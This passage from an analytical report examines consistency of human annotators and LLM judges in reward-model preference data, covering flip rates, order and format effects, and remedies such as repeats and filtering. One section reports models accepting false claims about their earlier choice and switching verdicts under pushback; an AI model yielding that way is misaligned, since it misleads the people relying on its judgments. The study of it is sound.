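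It is unclear what the 18.6% measures. For each request, the team repeatedly drew five annotators, as a small labelling project might, and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 requests when the five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be the 17 requests out of about 91, or all 28 out of about 150. If it is the second, dropping the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts, and the 18.6% also includes changes from dropping the more consistent ones.

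No language model was trained on the filtered ratings in this analysis, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The ratings also come from American annotators, who judged requests in English rather than responses. Those judgments can still matter in training, for example if they decide whether the model should refuse. A developer who drops the less consistent half without checking for a difference in standards would probably train a model that refuses more, and might wrongly credit the change to cleaner data.

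### From flip rates to lost reward

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices, which would happen if annotators picked their usual side 80% of the time and the other side 20% of the time. That 20% is above the level at which Wu's smaller model lost half its margin (16.3%) and below the level for the larger model (32.6%). These results don't show that human inconsistency removes about half of developers' reward signal.

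Wu's swaps added to the inconsistency already in HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noise. That may be too low, because if the researchers and annotators made errors equally often and independently, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24% for each. The margin would then have halved when 33% of all labels were wrong for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one. If 12.5% of the labels were already wrong, those figures would be 25% and 37%. In a dataset with 20% of its labels on the unusual side, that share is lower than all four figures.

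When an annotator chooses against her usual side, it also isn't necessarily an error, because how often she does so reflects how close the two responses are. If she picks A 80% of the time, the correct reward gap is 1.4 points. If someone then reversed 20% of all her labels at random, A's share would fall to 68% and the learned gap to 0.75 points. Wu's experiment resembles this random reversal, not the annotator's own variation.

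The 20% figure may be too high, because it counts moves to "about the same" as flips. If those moves were as common as is plausible, only about 9% of labels would go against the usual side. If annotators had fixed preferences on some pairs and guessed on the rest, no single corruption rate would describe the data.

Random label swaps are an even poorer model of a format effect, because collecting more labels doesn't average a format effect out. In Bansal's experiment, the two formats produced opposite winners on 34% of decided pairs, but random errors alone would cause that much disagreement if each set of labels were wrong about 22% of the time. The experiment can't separate those errors from a shift in one direction shared by annotators, so the 34% can't be converted into a loss of reward either.

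None of these four studies collects ratings and comparisons from separate groups of people, trains a reward model on each set, and then uses both reward models to train language models of the size companies deploy. Bansal and colleagues used labels from GPT-3.5, and Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate and compare responses in one sitting. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign annotators to rate or compare the same responses, and have another group repeat the comparisons to show how much two reward models differ when the format stays the same. New people would then judge the finished language models in both formats.

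With one judgment per prompt and no ties, the final judging would need about 1,100 prompts per language model to reliably detect a six-point difference in win rate, like the one in Bansal's human comparisons. It would need about 39,000 to detect a one-point difference, like the one that remained after fine-tuning Alpaca-7B.

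## Language models as annotators under the same tests

A large part of the appeal of LLM judges is that they cost much less than human annotators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that 19,500 comparisons cost less than $7 with a cheap model and about $82,000 with people. Replacing annotators with language models would also remove format effects if the models gave the same verdict regardless of question format. Researchers have tested LLM judges with most of the format changes described for people, though mainly on models from 2023 to 2025.

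### Scores and comparisons

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues ran their format test on GPT-3.5 as well as on people, with 42,000 pairs instead of 500.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, as a share of pairs where both formats picked one | 34% | 38% |

Overall, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference between formats less often than people did, but only because it declared more ties in both formats. When it picked a winner in both, it reversed slightly more often than people. Its agreement between formats, corrected for chance, was close to zero (a kappa of 0.06, against 0.11 for people).

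A comparison counted as a tie when GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order of the responses, not when it called them equal. This happened for 47.1% of pairs, and coin flips would have produced 50%. The remaining pairs should be the clear ones, since the same response won in both orders. But when GPT-3.5 rated the two responses in these pairs differently, it gave the higher rating to the losing response 38% of the time. Different tastes might explain such disagreement between Bansal's two groups of workers, but they can't explain it here, because one model gave both the ratings and the choices.

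GPT-4 did somewhat better, giving different verdicts on 50% of pairs, with a margin of error of about four points. The 50% figure doesn't separate ties from reversals.

The newer study, published in December 2025, introduced a test called SAGE, with 13 judges and 650 questions. Each question had six answers. Six models of different strengths wrote the answers in the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of them in the hard set. Each judge scored every answer twice and also compared the answers in pairs. On average, the answer with the higher score also won the comparison 64% of the time in the easy set and 34% in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat had the highest rates, 78% and 42%.

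A judge that picked winners at random in both formats would match half the time, so a match rate of 34% almost certainly means that ties counted as mismatches. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though it could call a tie. The paper reports that these direct choices can be substantially better than choices based on scores, so some mismatches in the SAGE test may be due to differences between responses that the scores were too coarse to record.

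With weaker judges, a comparison may instead produce a winner where the judge has no real preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's scores for two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. On many questions with almost no gap, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Switching from scores to comparisons can therefore add information or noise, and repeating the comparison in both orders helps to tell which.

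The SAGE study had a human baseline for response order but none for the difference between scoring responses and comparing them. The closest match between people and a model on format is still Bansal's 34% versus 38%, from a model that is now three years old.

### Response order

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges from 2023 and 2024 in more than 150,000 evaluations, using three measures:

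- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it receives the identical prompt several times.
- Position consistency is how often it picks the same winner after the two answers swap places.
- Preference fairness shows which position it favours, from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the second).

For pairs, preference fairness is the share of pairs where the judge picked the answer shown second in both orders, minus the share where it picked the answer shown first in both. The table gives results for four judges on general questions, and its last column gives their preference fairness on software development tasks.

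| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness | Preference fairness, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 changed its winner on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Chance explains little of this, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time it saw the same prompt. Its preference fairness was close to zero because it favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on about as many others. A developer who counted only how often the second answer won would miss this position effect.

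If annotators had caused all of the tilt towards the second response in HelpSteer2, it would be 0.05 on the same scale. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller tilts than that on general questions and much larger ones on software tasks, in opposite directions. A correction estimated on one kind of task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

Judges changed their verdicts most when the answers were close in quality, while length made little difference. Newer models showed the same pattern in the SAGE test. The SAGE researchers also had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions from each set. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, and the format results from the hard set.

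| Judge | Verdict changed with order, easy set | Verdict changed with order, hard set | Scores matched comparisons, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 40.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | Not tested |

In the hard set, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were clearly more consistent than the students when the order of a pair was reversed. Even their lead is doubtful, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. The students' 33.2% rate of changed verdicts therefore includes differences in taste between two people, whereas each model was compared with itself. Students who judged both orders after forgetting the first would probably have changed their verdicts less often.

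Of the 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent when the order changed but ranked only eighth when the format changed. Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent when the order changed but ranked third when the format changed. A judge's consistency on one test is poor evidence of its consistency on the other.

The SAGE team also tested whether each judge's verdicts fitted a single ranking of the six answers. Comparing every pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts per question, and the team counted how many would have to change to make them consistent. In the hard set, the average was 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 6.5 for the students. Each pair whose verdict depends on which answer is shown first requires at least one change. Such pairs account for at least 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's changes and 5.0 of the students', so almost all of GPT-5-Chat's contradictions came from response order. The students'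 verdicts contained more contradictions of another kind, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which are to be expected when different people judge different pairs.

More recently, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the order of the texts changed the preferred one on 24% to more than 45% of pairs, depending on the model. The models' confidence gave little warning of these changes, since it was above 0.95 in both orders on about three quarters of the affected pairs. By contrast, the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days were somewhat more consistent when they had stated a strong preference.

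### Wording of the instructions

Subasic and colleagues gave five LLM judges the same rewordings of scoring instructions that their freelancers had used. To measure how much verdicts vary without rewording, they ran one wording five times with the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, close to zero. Agreement between the five runs was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89.

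Across the five wordings, the models' kappa fell to an average of 0.40. The paper's text gives 0.24, perhaps because that figure also counts disagreement between the models. The freelancers' kappa was 0.60 to 0.80, depending on how the team calculated it, so people appear more consistent than the models when a question is reworded.

At a temperature of 0.7, the judges reached a kappa of only 0.39 across five runs with the same wording. Rewording the instructions therefore made an almost deterministic judge's answers vary about as much as ordinary randomness does when the instructions stay the same.

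The effect varied widely between tasks. Agreement averaged 0.69 when judges scored whether an answer stuck to the supplied evidence and 0.28 when they scored open-ended answers. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.90 on the evidence task but 0.15 on whether a reply was "understandable". The 0.15 figure may exaggerate the problem, because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if a judge says "yes" to nearly everything. On yes/no questions, the original wording matched the majority answer across the five wordings 94.7% of the time. On graded scales, no score had a majority across the five wordings for about 41% of items.

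Rewording could also change which of four language models ranked first. The top model changed under three of the four rewordings on a test of factual correctness, but the ranking never changed on one set of conversations. Each task had only 100 items, so a few verdicts could change the order of models of similar quality.

The team argues that newer models have the same weakness, based on a comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o. But that comparison measured how often the two models agreed with each other, which was high on factual tasks (0.82) and low on summaries (0.25). It doesn't show whether GPT-5.1's scores change less when the wording changes.

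### Telling a judge that it chose the other response

Wu tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on a version of the swapped-choice experiment. Each model picked the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then thanked the model for preferring the other response and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. In the human experiment, participants failed to object to 91% of the swaps.

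The models had an easier task than the participants because they could still see their original choice and explanation in the conversation, while the participants had to rely on memory. Wu therefore repeated the test with the explanation removed, leaving only the label of the chosen response. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. It fell in one model, and six kept detecting almost every false statement. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the claim against their earlier text, while others could reread the responses and work out which one they preferred. The paper's abstract describes a surge to over 50%, but this applies to at most four of the 15 models.

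Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly named the model's choice but said the other response was much better and told the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Wu didn't test this on people, so there is no human figure for comparison.

As with the human swaps, neither result affects a project that stores only the first answer. They matter more when judges see one another's opinions before deciding. In the SAGE test, researchers had several copies of one model debate each pair. The debate made verdicts more dependent on response order in three of four tests, and for a small Qwen model, the share of easy pairs affected rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. The researchers didn't test whether pressure to agree caused this.

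### Steady judges and accurate judges

Models are much more consistent than people when they answer an identical question twice. They are less consistent when someone rewords the instructions, and most of those tested are no more consistent than people when two similar answers swap places. The advantage on identical questions comes largely from the temperature setting. A model at a temperature near zero repeats almost the same calculation, so its consistency is weak evidence of how clearly one response is better.

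The SAGE team argues that consistency is a good guide to accuracy. If a judge contradicts itself about a pair, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the number of contradictions sets a minimum for the number of errors. Across the 13 judges, those whose verdicts changed more with the order of the answers also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But the minimum doesn't count mistakes a judge makes consistently. The correlation may also arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate, in which case making a particular judge more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

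In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) used two small language models from 2024 as judges and had each score 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B on 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human annotators, and Llama's were on average 23 points too high out of 100. The study shows that a judge can be highly consistent and still inaccurate, though it is weak evidence about stronger judges, especially as a tiny GPT-2 model wrote the answers.

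An inconsistent judge can also be good enough for some purposes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency and disagreement with people are both concentrated on close pairs, which often matter least for recovering the order in which people rank systems. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for best-of-n, where the judge has to choose among many similar answers from one model, as in SAGE's hard set.

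Agreement with people can be misleading too. GPT-3.5's agreement score with the majority of three of Bansal's annotators was 60.5%, close to a fourth annotator's 62.7%. But the scoring gave half a point when only one of the two answers compared was a tie, so a judge that always answered "equal" would score about 65%. Its answers would stay the same whatever the order, wording or format, but a reward model would learn nothing from them.

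## Ways to measure and reduce format effects

LLM judges also have format effects, so developers who want to know what their labels measure have to build checks into the annotation process. Among the proposed remedies, randomising the order of responses takes almost no extra work, but properly testing whether ratings and comparisons agree takes hundreds of judgments that add no new training pairs.

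### Response order

A project that already randomises response order and collects several judgments per pair can also show each pair in both orders equally often, at no extra cost. If four annotators judge a pair, two can see each order, which cancels most of the position effect for that pair.

Developers could also include some pairs that contain two copies of the same response. The copies are equally good, so a consistent preference for the second one can only come from its position. If annotators caused the whole preference for the second response in HelpSteer2, they would pick the second copy 53.3% of the time in a forced choice. A developer would need about 1,800 such judgments for an 80% chance of detecting this effect. That is 7% of the roughly 25,000 judgments NVIDIA collected, and none of them would be useful for training. Ordinary pairs in random order can reveal the same effect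 from judgments the developer needs anyway.

Identical pairs are more useful in small numbers, to check individual annotators. Someone who picks the same side on 18 of 20 identical pairs almost certainly favours that side out of habit, since only about one in 2,500 people choosing at random would be that lopsided. If the form has a tie button, identical pairs also show whether annotators use it when they should. The drawback is that annotators may recognise these pairs and take the real ones less seriously. This case for identical pairs is based on arithmetic, not on a trial with annotators.

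Developers can also correct for order during training. Wang and colleagues trained models that read both responses and argue for one, and included each pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. This raised the RewardBench score from 86.8 to 88.1. Swapping teaches the model not to favour a position, but it can't correct a label that an annotator chose because of a response's position. It doesn't help an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately.

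### Repeated judgments

A developer can measure the flip rate by showing annotators a small share of their pairs again, after enough time for them to forget their answers. If each repeat were independent, the number needed to estimate a flip rate f to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would be

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / 0.05²

For the 32% upper estimate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, this gives about 335 repeats. For a flip rate of 14%, it gives about 185.

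Repeats from the same annotator aren't independent, because some people are more consistent than others. If the average flip rate is 32% and annotators' own rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of repeats needed to estimate the average depends heavily on how many people supply them.

| Annotators | Repeats needed in total | Repeats per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | – |
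| 20 | 1,400 | 70 |
| 50 | 460 | 9 |
| 100 | 380 | 4 |

With ten annotators, the margin of error can't fall below about six points however many judgments each one repeats, because the ten may happen to be unusually careful or careless. Asking many annotators for a few repeats each is therefore better than testing a few thoroughly. In a project the size of HelpSteer2, 380 repeats would be about 1.5% of the judgments.

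Half of the repeats should show the responses in the original order and half in the reverse order, so that a habit of picking the second response isn't mistaken for consistency.

Asking an annotator the same question twice provides the baseline that the Bansal experiment lacked, but it doesn't make any label more accurate. A developer could average the two answers, but a new annotator's judgment would usually add more information than a second answer from the same person.

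### Two formats on the same responses

A developer can test whether ratings and comparisons favour different responses by having annotators judge a random subset of pairs twice. The second judgment uses the same format for half of the subset and the other format for the rest. Suppose people reverse 25% of their choices when the format stays the same and 34% when it changes. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 400 second judgments in each half, and more if many ratings tie. The same annotators should judge both halves, so that differences in their consistency largely cancel.

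A second format can also add information that the first one missed. Wang and colleagues improved a ratings-trained reward model by training it further on new comparisons. Training it instead on comparisons derived from the original ratings left its RewardBench score flat, at 92.9 against 93.0. The gain must therefore have come from the new judgments, though not necessarily from their format, since a second round of ratings might also have helped.

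They ran a similar test on a language model, using direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge, the model trained on real comparisons scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6. On Arena Hard, the scores were 52.8 and 47.7. This is some evidence for collecting comparisons if a developer plans to train on them. But the starting model had scored 38.1 and 55.7, so neither version clearly improved on it. The judge itself compared responses, which may also favour the model trained on comparisons.

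Instead of giving every pair both formats, a developer could let the results so far decide which format to use next. Goldberger and Rudi built a method that does this when the aim is to pick the best few items from a large pool. It gives each item one hidden value u and treats a thumbs-up as a comparison with a fixed bar, u₀:

P(thumbs-up for A) = Φ(0.316 × (u_A − u₀))

P(A over B) = Φ(0.439 × (u_A − u_B))

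Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the Bradley-Terry formula. The larger multiplier makes comparisons more accurate. In the simulations, a comparison of two random items picks the better one 85% of the time, while a rating correctly places an item above or below the bar 75% of the time. An item one standard deviation above average gets a thumbs-up 84% of the time and beats an average item in 92% of comparisons.

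Because ratings and comparisons both inform the same hidden values, each judgment can change the estimates of other items. Suppose A has beaten B and C has beaten D. If B then beats C, the model raises its estimate of A and lowers its estimate of D, though neither was in that comparison. At each step, the method chooses the judgment that most reduces the expected loss from wrongly including or excluding an item, per unit of annotation cost. This leads it to collect ratings across many items first, then comparisons of the items near the cut-off.

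Goldberger and Rudi simulated pools of 10 to 160 items with a budget of four units per item. Each rating used one unit, and each comparison used two or three. They measured how much less value the chosen items had than the truly best ones.

- Using only ratings made the shortfall 1.3 to 16 times as large as the adaptive method did.
- Using only comparisons worked about as well as mixing when a comparison cost two units. When the cost rose to three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.
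- A simple rule of spending half the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons did worse than the adaptive method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

The simple rule came close enough in some settings that a small project might prefer it. The adaptive method also depends on a correct estimate of how accurate the annotators are. When annotators were much more accurate than the method assumed, its shortfall in the two bigger pools tested was 41% and 74% larger than when the assumed accuracy was correct.

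Goldberger and Rudi simulated all the judgments, and their simulation leaves out the main format effect. They varied the annotators' accuracy and strictness, but the same hidden value always determined both ratings and comparisons. If the format changes which qualities people weigh most, no single value fits both. An adaptive method could then hide the problem. It would mostly collect ratings for poor responses and comparisons for good ones, so a difference between formats would look like a difference in quality. A developer who uses such a method should still collect both ratings and comparisons for a random subset of responses.

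### Filtering for agreement

NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 to reduce random error. Dropping the 10% of pairs where even the three most similar grades were more than two points apart raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

Random guessing would produce almost the same final figures. If three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, only 28% of pairs would pass the spread rule, but the weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. Removing pairs whose grades average zero would raise it to about 0.86. With five guessers per pair, the spread rule would never drop a pair, because at least three of the five must favour the same response and their grades can differ by at most two points.

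The evidence that NVIDIA's annotators weren't guessing is the raw kappa, which would be zero if they were, and the small share of pairs that the spread rule removed. The kappa of 0.878 adds almost no further evidence because it mainly reflects the rule for choosing which judgments to keep.

Filtering also discards information about how divided annotators were. If four annotators give −3, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure drops the −3 as an outlier and records that Response 2 is better by two grades, so the training data no longer include one person's judgment that Response 1 was much better. Even a plain majority vote makes preferences look stronger than they are. If 70% of annotators favour a response, the majority in a panel of three favours it 78% of the time, and the gap between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores grows from 0.85 to 1.29.

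Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on three versions of the data, and filtering produced a better model on the test NVIDIA used. Few other remedies have any evidence from training.

| Training data | RewardBench score | Score on Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three most similar grades, disputed pairs dropped | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Three most similar grades, disputed pairs kept | 92.7 | 84.2 |
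| All grades, disputed pairs kept | 92.3 | 82.2 |

The differences are small, and the team again reported the best-scoring checkpoint and learning rate for each version. In a separate check, removing 42 prompts that shared a phrase with the benchmark lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, so a tiny change in the data can shift the score by 0.4 points. The steady drop on Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model prefers a great answer to a good one, is more convincing. But every pair in RewardBench has an accepted winner, so it can't show whether filtering made the model worse on questions people disagree about.

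Filtering can't remove an effect that annotators share, because the affected pairs have high agreement and stay in the data.

### Consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell which judgments reflect a real preference. The last column of the table below adds an example of an annotator each check would miss.

| Check | What the developer collects | What a low score suggests | Who passes anyway |
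|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item in a later session | The annotator has no preference | Someone who always picks the second response, if the order stays the same |
| Framing | Equivalent items in different words | She forms her view from the wording | Someone who ignores the wording and picks the longer response |
| Order | The same pair in both orders | She settles for an early answer or anchors on it | Someone who always picks the longer response |
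| Cross-item | Several items about the same value | She has no coherent position | Someone who misunderstands the value in the same way each time |

For comparisons, the first three scores are the share of items on which the two answers match. The cross-item score is the correlation between answers to related items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining the four scores into one reliability score for each annotator, using either their weighted average or the lowest of them. Training would then multiply each annotator's loss by that score, so that unreliable annotators count for less. Whether this would improve a reward model is an open question.

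Estimating the flip rate of a whole project is much easier than deciding which annotators to exclude, because scores for individuals need more data than a small repeat subset provides. Suppose a developer repeats 20 pairs per annotator and excludes anyone who makes the same choice as before on 10 or fewer. About 41% of annotators who guess at random would pass, and 7% of annotators with a true repeat rate of 68% would fail.

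None of the four checks can find annotators who consistently apply the wrong standard. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups.

### Testing guidelines and keeping records

A pilot study can find gaps in the guidelines before they affect thousands of labels. If an unclear case comes up in 5% of pairs, a pilot of 60 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a case that comes up in 0.5% of pairs, the same chance requires about 600 pairs.

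High agreement in a pilot does not show that the guidelines work. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it. Tight deadlines can too, because people in a hurry rely on the same superficial cues. A pilot should therefore include pairs for which the developer already knows which response the rule favours, such as a helpful letter containing a false legal claim paired with a truthful answer that includes no letter. If annotators agree on the wrong response, the guidelines have failed, even if kappa is high.

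Developers should also store the question format, the order of the responses, the guideline version, the date and an anonymous annotator number with each label. These records make later corrections possible, though they don't reduce any effect themselves. For example, a statistician can use the response order to add a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula, and a developer can use the guideline version to avoid mixing labels that followed opposite priority rules. James also recommends documenting annotators' training and the interface, and reporting the spread of the labels as well as a single agreement figure.

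The lack of such records has already limited research. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because most widely used preference data has no repeated items, varied wording or information about when people answered. They could look for inconsistency only where someone happened to have rated similar material more than once.

### Costs and returns

Checks take money and annotators' time away from collecting new labels, so developers have good reason to ask how much they help. Evidence that these remedies improve a trained model exists only for NVIDIA's filtering and its swapped pairs for one type of judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks on every item would be expensive, but argue that small repeated subsets and targeted tests can still be informative. They leave open how little checking is enough.

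The smaller checks are easy to justify. Spending 1.5% of a budget on repeats increases the standard error of an average by less than 1%, too little to notice in the finished model. Randomising the order and storing a few extra fields take even fewer resources. The two-format test is harder to justify as a requirement for every project, because collecting a second judgment on 800 items would be about 3% of the work on a dataset like HelpSteer2, and far more on a small one.

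But skipping the test can cost more. A developer who sees annotators disagree may hire five per pair instead of three, which raises the annotation bill by two thirds but doesn't remove a shift caused by the question format.
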